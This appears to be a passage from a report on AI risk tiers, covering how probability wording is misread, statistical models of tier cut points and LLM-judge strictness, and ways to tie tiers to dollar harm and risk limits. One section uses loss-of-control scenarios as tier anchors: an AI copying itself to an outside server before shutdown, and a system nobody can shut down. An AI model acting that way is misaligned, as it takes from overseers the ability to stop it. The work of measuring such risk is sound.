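The step from "very low" to "low" also depends on the reader. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who led the group, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a key to standardize its probability terms, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people to read sentences from an IPCC report and give the probability each phrase conveyed. The participants' answers often differed from the key, even when they had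 it in front of them.

In a 2014 study, Budescu and colleagues repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought their answers closer to the IPCC's definitions and made readers in different languages agree more.

These experiments tested members of the public, and specialists who work with AI risk reports may be more consistent. But differences in interpretation compound when an argument combines several such phrases. In its August report, Anthropic argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A reader who takes these as 1% and 70% gets a 0.3% chance of unmitigated misalignment. A reader who takes them as 10% and 55% gets 4.5%, which is 15 times as high. Because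 people tend to read such phrases as closer to 50%, readers may well end up nearer the second figure and see more risk than the writer meant.

### Common tiers or room to experiment

Regulators could solve much of this by requiring every developer to use the same tiers. Common thresholds would make ratings comparable and prevent a company from quietly weakening its own. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their thresholds vague. Common thresholds might also remove that incentive.

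The case for waiting to standardise tiers is that nobody yet knows what they should be. SaferAI's researchers combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion and got 75% for governance but 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds. They suggest that good governance practices already exist and companies haven't adopted them, while good methods for setting AI risk thresholds may not exist yet. A regulator that standardised thresholds now could lock in a poor definition and give developers less reason to look for a better one.

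Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such efforts remain voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Experimenting with different frameworks is useful only if others can compare the results, which is hard when each company leaves out different parts of its definitions.

Regulators could instead standardise the description and leave the cut points to developers. Each company would state who gets the help, what the baseline is, how much help is needed to reach a tier and whether safeguards are included. When it changed a definition, it would explain why and rate a few older models under both versions. If a model was High under the old definition and below High under the new one, readers would see that the cut point had moved. This would take developers little extra work, since they could reuse existing test results for many of the older models.

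### Checks before comparing two tiers

Before treating two tiers as equivalent, or one as worse than the other, a reader should check these points:

- **The thing rated.** Both labels should describe capability, or both residual risk. They should also cover the same object, since one may apply to a single model and the other to everything a company runs.
- **The definition.** The actor, the task, the baseline and the required help should match in the versions that applied on each date.
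- **The evidence.** One developer may have tested harder, or chosen the higher tier as a precaution. A later rating may also include facts that were unknown when the earlier one appeared.
- **The unit of harm.** Tiers for different hazards need estimates of harm in a common unit. Matching names are not enough.

If the labels fail these checks, a shared test can still compare the models. AISI, for example, ran GPT-5.6 Sol and both Astra models on the same simulated network. Such a test of models from different companies would show which performs better on that task, whatever each developer calls its tiers.

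## Can statistical models estimate the distances between tiers?

Statistical models can estimate distances between tiers, but the distances describe how raters assign tiers, not how much harm each tier involves. All these models treat a rating as a coarse reading of something continuous. A thermometer that shows only "cold", "mild", "warm" and "hot" gives this kind of reading, since each word covers a range of temperatures. Under this assumption, an analyst can estimate the cut points between tiers from the ratings instead of assuming equal steps.

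### Estimating cut points from counts

The simplest version is the cumulative model:

P(rating at most *k*) = *F*(*cₖ* − *θ*).

Here *θ* is the average position of a system's cases on the hidden scale, and *cₖ* is the cut point between Tier *k* and the tier above. *F* is the cumulative curve of an assumed distribution. For a standard bell curve, *F*(0) is 50% and *F*(1) is about 84%. A system with a higher *θ* has fewer cases at or below any given tier.

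Suppose evaluators rate many cases from System A and put 50% in Tier 1, 20% in Tier 2, 25% in Tier 3 and 5% in Tier 4. The hidden scale has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst sets A's average to 0 and uses one standard deviation as the unit. The three cut points are then 0, 0.52 and 1.64, because 50%, 70% and 95% of a bell curve lie below them. Tier 2 is therefore 0.52 units wide and Tier 3 is 1.12, about twice as wide. Tiers 1 and 4 are open-ended, so they have no finite width.

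If System B's average is half a unit higher, the same cut points predict its ratings.

| System | *θ* | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| B | 0.5 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 36.4% | 12.6% |

Software estimates the averages and cut points together from the number of cases each system has in each tier. Numbering the tiers 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would give the same result, because the calculation uses only these counts.

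Syiem and Velloso fitted this model to 102 people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how useful they found a training exercise. The cut points were −2.59, −1.88, −1.14 and −0.25, so the three middle levels were fairly close to equal in width, at 0.71, 0.74 and 0.90 units. But only one person answered 1, and the lowest cut point had a standard error of 0.44, more than half the width of the level above it.

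### How much comes from the assumed curve

We can't test the shape of *F* with counts from only one system. For System A, three different curves fit the counts perfectly but give different tier widths. A bell curve makes Tier 3 about 2.1 times as wide as Tier 2. A logistic curve, which has slightly heavier tails, makes it 2.5 times as wide, and one common curve with a long upper tail makes it 2.9 times.

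A second system, B, provides a partial check because the standard model assumes that B differs from the first system by the same shift at every cut point. Suppose B had 31% of its cases in Tier 1, 20% in Tier 2, 44% in Tier 3 and 5% in Tier 4. The estimated shift would be half a unit at the lower two cut points and zero at the top one. This pattern is plausible for an AI system that causes more moderate incidents but not more catastrophes.

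A single shift also implies that one system dominates the other. If their exceedance shares cross, the standard model can't be right, but its estimate of *θ* will still rank them. Syiem and Velloso describe tests of the assumption and extensions that let the spread or the shift vary. The extensions fit better, but they no longer give the analyst one number for how far apart the two systems are.

### Strict and lenient judges

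Ratings also depend on who gives them. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and is named partly after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, separates the judge from the thing judged. For risk tiers, one can write it as

log [P(Tier *k*) / P(Tier *k* − 1)] = *θ* − *δ* + *s* − *τₖ*.

- *θ* is the system's propensity to behave in ways that receive high tiers.
- *δ* is the item's difficulty. A difficult test task rarely produces high-tier behaviour from any system.
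- *s* is the rater's severity. A strict rater gives higher risk tiers to the same behaviour.
- *τₖ* is the step threshold for moving from Tier *k* − 1 to Tier *k*.

The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. (Published versions usually subtract severity, because in an exam a strict marker gives lower scores.)

A lenient judge and a strict judge might rate similar cases from two systems, choosing only between Tier 1 and Tier 2. In this example, the lenient judge rates most of System A's cases, and the strict judge rates most of System B's.

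| System | Lenient judge: cases in Tier 2 | Strict judge: cases in Tier 2 | Total in Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 80 (25%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 35% |
| B | 2 of 20 (10%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 42% |

B looks worse overall, although both judges gave A the higher share of Tier 2 ratings. The odds of a Tier 2 rating from the lenient judge are 1 to 3 for A and 1 to 9 for B. From the strict judge, they are 3 to 1 for A and 1 to 1 for B. A's odds are three times B's with each judge, so the model places A log 3 = 1.10 logits above B. The strict judge's odds are nine times the lenient judge's for each system, so the estimated difference between the judges is log 9 = 2.20 logits. If each judge had rated half of each system's cases, 50% of A's ratings and 30% of B's would have been Tier 2.

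The correction works only because both judges rated both systems. If the lenient judge had rated only A and the strict judge only B, the analyst couldn't tell whether B's poor ratings came from a strict judge or a bad system. Evaluators who plan to use several judges should therefore have them rate some of the same cases.

Language models used as judges can differ widely in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest 189 below. Yet every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure strictness, because it stays the same when a judge takes 100 points off every essay.

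Updating a judge can have the same effect as replacing it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who upgraded the judge between two releases could mistake a shift like this for a change in the systems being evaluated.

Correcting a judge's average error isn't always enough for a threshold decision. At a pass mark of 600, one strict judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, taking the human marks as correct. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-marked essays to remove the judge's average error. Wrong fails dropped to 10%, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side. Errors in the human marks probably account for some of these. Others may occur because a judge's strictness varies with essay quality, which a single number for *s* can't represent. On two of four sets of English essays,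 the judges were harsher on better essays, and on another set they were harsher on worse ones.

### Nine language models rate hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the Rasch approach to a scale with much more serious upper levels. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments on ten items, including whether a comment is insulting, calls for violence or calls for mass killing. Nine of the items have five levels, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate up to 5,990 of the comments.

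The comparison of the language models' strictness with people's used 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. All nine models flagged hateful content more readily than the median person. GPT-5.4 was closest to the median and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest. The two differed by 1.09 logits, so for the same comment, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

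Sachdeva and Boudol also checked whether the step thresholds rose from each level to the next, as they should. Psychometricians call the steps disordered when a threshold is lower than the one before it. The table shows the effect of disordered steps for a case halfway along a three-tier scale.

| Step thresholds | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order: −1, then 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
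| Disordered: 1, then −1 | 42% | 16% | 42% |

When the steps are disordered, Tier 2 is not the most likely rating anywhere on the hidden scale, and cases pass from mostly Tier 1 to mostly Tier 3. The language models' ratings showed little order in the thresholds for the three most extreme items: dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

The usual check on raters, which measures how much they agree, would have missed this. On the violence item, the language models scored 0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, while the human raters scored 0.697. But agreement shows only that raters choose similar levels. If nine raters always gave the same rating as each other but used only "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", they would agree perfectly, and their ratings would contain no information about the distances between the three levels in between.

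Disordered steps are a reason to look at the tier's definition, but they don't prove that raters are confused, since they can also appear when a tier covers a very narrow range. They can't appear in the cumulative model, because its cut points are in order by construction, so that model doesn't provide this warning.

Sachdeva and Boudol also tested whether distances carry over from one group of raters to another. They built one scale from the human ratings and another from the language models' ratings. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale. This difference in spacing is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat the estimated gaps as a property of the tiers.

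### Raters who avoid the ends of the scale

Some raters pull their ratings towards the middle of the scale without being strict or lenient overall. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) found this in language models that can read images. The models scored clock drawings, which clinicians use to screen for cognitive impairment, from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate).

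GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of 597 drawings, but it often scored drawings at the ends of the scale too close to the middle. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. It did use the top score, giving a 5 to 26 drawings that people had scored 4. Showing it 30 scored examples raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on drawings that people had scored 5, but only from 35% to 41% on those they had scored 0. The tendency to score toward the middle was stronger in the study's Gemini and Claude models.

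The same habit in a safety evaluation would distort the estimated distances. Suppose 10% of cases belong in Tier 4, but the raters move half of them down to Tier 3. On a bell curve, the cut point between the two tiers moves from 1.28 to 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. Tier 3 now looks wider and Tier 4 looks further away, only because the raters were reluctant to use the top tier. An analyst can give each rater separate step thresholds to allow for differences in this habit, but if every rater shares it, the analyst can't detect it from the ratings alone.

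### Asking which case is worse

Another way to get distances is to drop the tiers and show raters two cases at a time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters call case B worse than case A depends only on the distance between them:

*θ*ᴮ − *θ*ᴬ = log [P(B worse) / P(A worse)].

If raters call B worse than A 75% of the time, the distance from A to B is log 3 = 1.10. If they call C worse than B 90% of the time, the distance from B to C is log 9 = 2.20. The distances add up to 3.30, so raters should call C worse than A about 96% of the time. Evaluators can test this prediction. They could place tiers on the scale by comparing typical incidents from each tier.

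A rater's overall strictness cancels out in these comparisons because it applies to both cases, but other biases remain. Katoch and colleagues extended the model to allow for them and fitted it to GPT-4's judgments of a set of chatbot answers, together with ordinal scores. They estimated that GPT-4 favoured models from its own family by 0.41 logits, which raises those models' odds of winning by about half. The corrected ranking ordered roughly one pair of models in ten differently from the simple ranking.

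That evidence for the correction is weaker than it sounds, because Katoch and colleagues give no margin of error for the favouritism and nobody knows the true ranking of those chatbots. The correction also raised the models from GPT-4's own family, although removing favouritism should presumably lower them. In simulations, where the true ranking is known, their combined method usually needed fewer comparisons than simple averages to get close to it.

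Paired comparisons have two further drawbacks for assessing risk. Katoch and colleagues point out that a comparison can show that A is better than B without revealing that both are bad, so they combine comparisons with ordinal scores. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences are consistent. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *Skewed Score*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to checking automated graders, that the model can't represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

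The model estimates distances between cases entirely from raters' disagreements about which case is worse, so the unit measures how easily raters confuse two cases. If every rater says that a destroyed database is worse than a rude reply, the estimated odds are infinite and the model can't place the two cases a finite distance apart. Evaluators can work around this by adding intermediate cases that raters sometimes disagree about.

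### Equal distances with unequal harm

This is the main limitation of all these methods. Suppose a model places typical incidents from four tiers at equal distances on the hidden scale.

| Incident typical of | Hidden position | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Tier 2 | 1 | $5,000 |
| Tier 3 | 2 | $50,000 |
| Tier 4 | 3 | $500 million |

The last step adds about 11,000 times as much damage as the one before it. The ratings can't show this, because raters would put the last incident in Tier 4 whether it cost $60,000 or $500 million.

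The same problem affects comparisons between systems. In the earlier example, B's average was half a unit above A's. With the damages in this table, B's expected harm is about 2.5 times A's, but if a Tier 4 incident cost only $60,000, the ratio would be about 1.6. A half-unit difference in averages is compatible with both ratios.

*AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI harms, uses only the order of severity levels, partly because it may not be possible to measure the distances between psychological, financial and physical harms meaningfully. This is safer when the aim is to describe harm. The hidden scale that a statistical model estimates is still useful for narrower purposes, such as correcting for a strict judge or checking whether a system's behaviour has changed. Dubois and colleagues also recommend using the cut points to check whether "one point higher" means the same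 thing throughout a grading scale. Converting the estimated distances into amounts of harm requires outside evidence about how much damage each tier represents.

### Too few severe cases, and errors that every rater shares

The top cut point usually matters most for safety, and it is the hardest to estimate. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) gives severity ratings for 1,498 incidents of direct financial harm, of which 1,166 had the lowest rating and only 10 had the highest. If severity is assumed to follow a bell curve, the top cut point is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 2.7. A sample a tenth of the size might contain only one case with the highest rating, and the interval would then run from 1.8 to 3.6.

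If no cases fall in the top tier, the data can't put an upper limit on the cut point between that tier and the one below. OpenAI's monitor, for example, flagged no level 4 behaviour in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, so its counts can't be used to estimate how far level 4 is from level 3. The Bayesian models in *Skewed Score* would still produce an estimate because they start from assumed values. In the paper's examples, those assumptions put each gap between neighbouring cut points at around 0.9 units, and almost certainly between 0.6 and 1.5. If a tier has hardly any cases, the estimated gap will mostly reflect the assumption. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits Rasch models to ratings of summaries and, as a precaution, checks that both human and AI raters have used all five categories.

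Adding raters doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Sachdeva and Boudol describe a comment about violence against disabled people that about 88% of human raters and about 88% of language models agreed was violent. However, 75% of the people and only 11% of the models said that it called for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that language models read the most severe items more literally. An analyst who had only the models' ratings would conclude that the comment fell well short of the highest level, and the near agreement among the nine models would make that conclusion look secure. To detect such errors, evaluators need cases whose tier they know from another source, such as expert review or observed outcomes.

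### When to merge tiers instead

When a scale works poorly, the best response is sometimes to use fewer tiers. The corpus's human ratings also had this problem. In the human-only scale that Sachdeva and Boudol used, just two of the ten items, sentiment and respect, kept all their original levels, while five, including violence and genocide, were reduced to two levels.

Merging two neighbouring tiers makes sense if raters can't reliably tell them apart and both lead to the same decision. If Tiers 2 and 3 both require routine monitoring, estimating the distance between them would serve no purpose. Merging also loses little information when raters rarely use the middle tier.

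An evaluator should keep a top tier even when it is nearly empty, and report the count, with an upper bound on the rate if the count is zero. If Tier 4 means an irreversible catastrophe and requires a shutdown, for example, merging it with Tier 3 would make the scale easier to model but hide the cases that matter most. If raters keep confusing two tiers that require different decisions, neither merging nor modelling will solve the problem, and the evaluator has to rewrite the definitions and rate the cases again.

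Evaluators should also decide which tiers to merge, if any, before comparing systems. Suppose one system has more cases at Tier 2 or above and another has more at Tier 3 or above. Merging Tiers 1 and 2 removes the comparison on which the first system looks worse, so an evaluator who chose the merger afterwards could make the second system appear worse at every tier.

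## Can tiers be tied to amounts of harm?

Developers can tie tiers to amounts of harm, at least roughly, but they need evidence from outside the ratings. The easiest method is to assign several plausible sets of numbers to the tiers and check whether the conclusion changes. With more evidence, evaluators can describe a typical incident for each tier, set lower and upper limits on the harm each tier covers, or model how a capability would lead to harm.

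### Trying several codings

Suppose evaluators rate 100 cases from each of two systems. System G has 60 cases in Tier 1, 30 in Tier 2 and 10 in Tier 3. System H has 75 in Tier 1, 20 in Tier 2, 3 in Tier 3 and 2 in Tier 4.

| Each tier compared with the one below | Average for G | Average for H | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as bad | 1.60 | 1.43 | G |
| 3 times as bad | 2.40 | 2.16 | G |
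| 5 times as bad | 4.60 | 5.00 | H |
| 10 times as bad | 13.60 | 25.75 | H |

The ranking changes when the factor is about 4.3. Anyone confident that every step is at least fivefold can conclude that H is worse, even if the steps are unequal, but someone who thinks the factor could be anywhere from 2 to 10 can't yet tell which is worse. Evaluators should also try uneven codings. With codes of 1, 10, 100 and 200, G looks worse again because Tier 4 is only twice as bad as Tier 3.

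Published severity scales give some idea of which codings are plausible. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk on a five-level scale. "Substantial" harm includes financial losses of $1 million to $100 million, and "severe" harm includes losses of $100 million to $10 billion. Each of these levels covers a hundredfold range, so coding them in equal steps would represent financial harm poorly.

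The study also averages the level numbers. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers tie at 3.49 out of 5, although the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years and the second 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, but if those percentages are right, assigning the levels numbers that rose steeply enough from one level to the next would break the tie and put dangerous capabilities ahead.

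### Anchoring each tier to a scenario

A scenario anchor is a concrete example of what belongs in a tier. For a coding agent, the Tier 2 anchor might be locking a team out of its files for an hour, and the Tier 4 anchor might be destroying a company's only copy of its customer database. Anchors give raters a common reference point and let people compare tiers without assigning them monetary values.

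Suppose one system has ten cases in Tier 2, and another has nine in Tier 1 and one in Tier 4. The first system is more harmful if each tier adds an equal amount of harm, but the second is more harmful if each tier is ten times worse than the one below. If the people responsible agree that losing the database is worse than ten lockouts, the second system is worse, because its nine Tier 1 cases can only add to the harm. This conclusion holds as long as the real cases resemble the anchors.

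Caputo and colleagues recommend using scenarios to define tiers for risks where numerical estimates would have unacceptably large error bars. The top tier is a harmful scenario that fully comes true, and lower tiers are partial versions of it. For loss of control, a middle tier might be an AI system that copies itself to an outside server before its developer shuts it down, and the top tier might be a system that nobody can shut down.

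Anchors for different kinds of harm are hard to match. In the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, the top level, "catastrophic", includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and "authoritarian lock-in". Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The deaths and dollars don't match consistently either. The threshold for "catastrophic" pairs $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, while the threshold for "substantial" pairs $1 million with a single casualty. A loss of $50 billion seems to have no level, since "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts above $100 billion.

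These details affect the study's main finding, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations carry on as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks above or below the 10% threshold.

### Giving each tier a lower and an upper limit

If each tier has numerical limits, they can be used to bound the total expected harm across a set of cases. For example, if Tiers 1 to 4 cover 0.1–1, 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 units of expected harm, the total is at least the sum of the cases' lower limits and at most the sum of their upper limits.

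| Cases | Least possible total | Greatest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten in Tier 2 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Nine in Tier 1, one in Tier 4 | 9 × 0.1 + 100 = 100.9 | 9 × 1 + 1,000 = 1,009 |
| Nine in Tier 1, one in Tier 3 | 9 × 0.1 + 10 = 10.9 | 9 × 1 + 100 = 109 |

The set with a Tier 4 case is worse than the ten Tier 2 cases wherever each case lies within its tier, because its total harm is at least 100.9 and theirs is at most 100. This would hold even if Tier 4 had no upper limit.

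The set with a Tier 3 case could be better or worse than the ten Tier 2 cases, since its total is between 10.9 and 109 and theirs is between 10 and 100. The conclusion about the Tier 4 case is firm, but one more Tier 2 case would undo it. The greatest possible total for the Tier 2 set would rise to 110, and the comparison would stay undecided until that set had more than a thousand cases.

Two systems can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges of total harm overlap. Suppose System P has 5, 3, 2 and 0 cases in Tiers 1 to 4, and System Q has 4, 3, 2 and 1. P's total is between 23.5 and 235 units, and Q's is between 123.4 and 1,234. If the average harm within each tier is the same for both systems, nine of the ten cases cancel out, leaving one Tier 4 case for Q against one Tier 1 case for P. Q is therefore worse by between 99 and 999.9 units. Because Q dominates P, the tier counts alone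 are enough to rank Q as worse, but the tier limits also give a rough estimate of how much worse.

Evaluators could settle more comparisons with narrower tiers, but only if they know enough to use them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues for bands that span orders of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues estimate the likelihood of a harmful scenario by multiplying three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. If each probability is between 1% and 10%, the product is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, a thousandfold range.

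### From a capability to an amount of damage

To place an AI model in a range of harm, evaluators need a risk model. It starts with a threat scenario that specifies who attacks whom, and how. They then estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. They make each estimate twice, once without the AI model and once with it.

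| | Without the AI model | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $54 million |

In this invented example, no single factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage is 2.7 times as high. The AI model adds $34 million a year in expected damage, which puts it in Tier 3 if one unit of harm is $1 million.

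The tier should depend on the $34 million rather than the factor of 2.7. Koessler and colleagues give the example that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean many more additional deaths than a 5% rise in shark deaths, because heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do.

The chance of success usually depends on several steps. An attacker who must complete five steps, with a 60% chance at each, succeeds about 8% of the time. If an AI model raises each chance to 70%, the attacker succeeds about 17% of the time. Modest improvements at every step can therefore more than double the number of successful attacks. But if one step remains nearly impossible, even a large improvement at another may add few successful attacks.

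### A published model of cyberattack risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model gives expected damage in dollars per year. The researchers based the baselines, in which attackers have little or no help from AI, on case studies and figures from police, government agencies and security companies. One expert checked each baseline.

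The researchers linked AI capability to the other estimates through two hacking tests. Cybench has 40 competition-style challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for finding them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached agreed to answer the questions about ransomware attacks on small companies. For each of about 50 questions, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers with each other and revised them. Repeating this for the other eight kinds of attack would have taken too long, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one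 human expert checked its answers for implausible ones.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values together and repeated this many times. The resulting spread of possible annual damage shows how uncertain the experts were.

With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was significantly higher still with a system that could solve all the test tasks. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios.

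In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, the estimated damage fell. Claude said this was because current AI tools could hinder or mislead skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues noticed that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower the average even if the typical case stays the same. For example, a 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of $100 million gives an expected damage of $10.9 million. A range of $1 million to $5 million would leave out the rare large attack, which accounts for most of that figure. At least part of the fall may therefore come from the estimation method.

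Claude and the human experts disagreed substantially in the one scenario that both assessed. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, the two sets of estimates could give increases in risk that differed by more than a factor of ten, the full width of a tier in the scale above. The experts' average was higher than the middle half of their simulated values because a minority of very high values pulled it up.

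The models leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards. They also can't give a total for all cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the results can help people set priorities. Using them to set priorities still calls for some caution, because most of the estimates came from one language model. AI systems have become much better at hacking since October 2025, so the estimates for a system that solves every task are probably now more relevant, but the human experts were least certain about them.

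### Can the method work outside cybersecurity?

Engineers have estimated risks this way since at least 1975, when an American study of nuclear reactors broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events and gave each a probability. Data on nuclear risks were often missing too. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has successfully used expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants.

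But engineers can list most of the ways in which a reactor might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this isn't true of the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and work in open-ended settings. They draw on a workshop with 22 experts and find no consensus on how best to model AI risk. This matters because the EU's code of practice requires companies to use "state of the art" methods without defining them.

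Cybersecurity is one of the easier areas in which to tie tiers to amounts of harm. Caputo and colleagues expect AI to cause minor cyber harms before major ones, because attackers will exploit weak systems before they can break into strong ones. Many of those attacks will be reported, so researchers can compare their predictions with what happened. Biological attacks are much rarer. Their absence in recent years puts an upper bound on the baseline risk, but is little help in estimating how much an AI model would raise it.

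### Setting a limit on risk

A developer that has estimated the harm still has to decide how much is acceptable, and other industries set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million per year to 1 in 100 billion per year. A company that copied its limit from another industry could therefore end up with one that is 100,000 times stricter or looser, depending on which industry it chose.

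A limit also needs a defined scope. American rules for rocket launches once had separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each at 30 in a million. The regulator later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same as the three added together. If an AI company divided cyberattacks into ten scenarios and applied its whole limit to each, it could accept ten times as much risk in total. The period covered also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes three years to develop.

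Because AI risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want such limits to inform decisions without determining them. Crossing a limit might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, instead of automatically blocking a release.

The best-known numerical threshold, in OpenAI's governance framework, is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. A 1 in 10 chance of killing 50 people is an expected five deaths, while a 1 in a million chance is an expected 0.00005. Because the threshold applies to single incidents, it also excludes harm that accumulates across them. Two hundred attacks that cost $10 million each would do $2 billion in damage, though none would reach the threshold.

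OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the same gap, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes. OpenAI could fill it by adding a probability, for example "less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to an incident with more than 50 deaths".

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend limits on a broader range of harms, including discrimination and unwelcome changes in social norms as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They advise developers to estimate likelihood and impact, compare them with a suitable baseline, and allow a safety margin. They don't set red lines themselves, and they warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They therefore recommend aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds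 and erring on the side of safety.

### The charge of false precision

Critics of numerical tiers can fairly say that "$34 million" looks like a measurement when it is mostly based on guesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks, and that test results alone can't reliably predict real-world risk. People can also quote a number without its error bars. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points to a lack of guidance on how to present estimates so that the uncertainty is preserved and people aren't encouraged to settle too early on a simplified score.

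The usual reply is that a vague tier carries the same uncertainty but makes it harder to see. A developer that writes "Tier 3" may still not know whether the model will add $5 million or $240 million of damage a year. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that a prediction with a word such as "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. A prediction of a tenfold rise in damage clearly needs review if there is no visible rise.

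I find no good answer to this reply where the developer publishes a range, but it doesn't defend a single figure.

Checking predictions against events also works much better for common harms than for rare ones. One expert might put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year and another at 1 in 10,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% likely on the first estimate and 99.9% likely on the second, so we would learn almost nothing from those years about who was right.

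Some harms are also hard to count. Caputo and colleagues give damage to fundamental rights and to the information environment as examples, and note that the outcomes of losing control of an AI system vary so much that their severity is hard to estimate. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse effects such as disruption of the labour market. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues struggled to rate harm to AI systems themselves, because they had to adapt a scale written for human and civil rights.

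Putting a dollar figure on such harms would give a number nobody could check, but simply leaving them out of a total treats them as zero. A developer can avoid both mistakes by keeping these harms out of the sum and giving them separate scenario-based tiers with their own limits.

### What to publish beside a tier

A developer that has built a risk model can publish the main results in a short table. The following table continues the invented example of the AI model that adds $34 million of damage a year.

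| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tier and its limits | Cybersecurity Tier 3: $10 million to $100 million of added expected damage per year |
| Estimate | $34 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $240 million |
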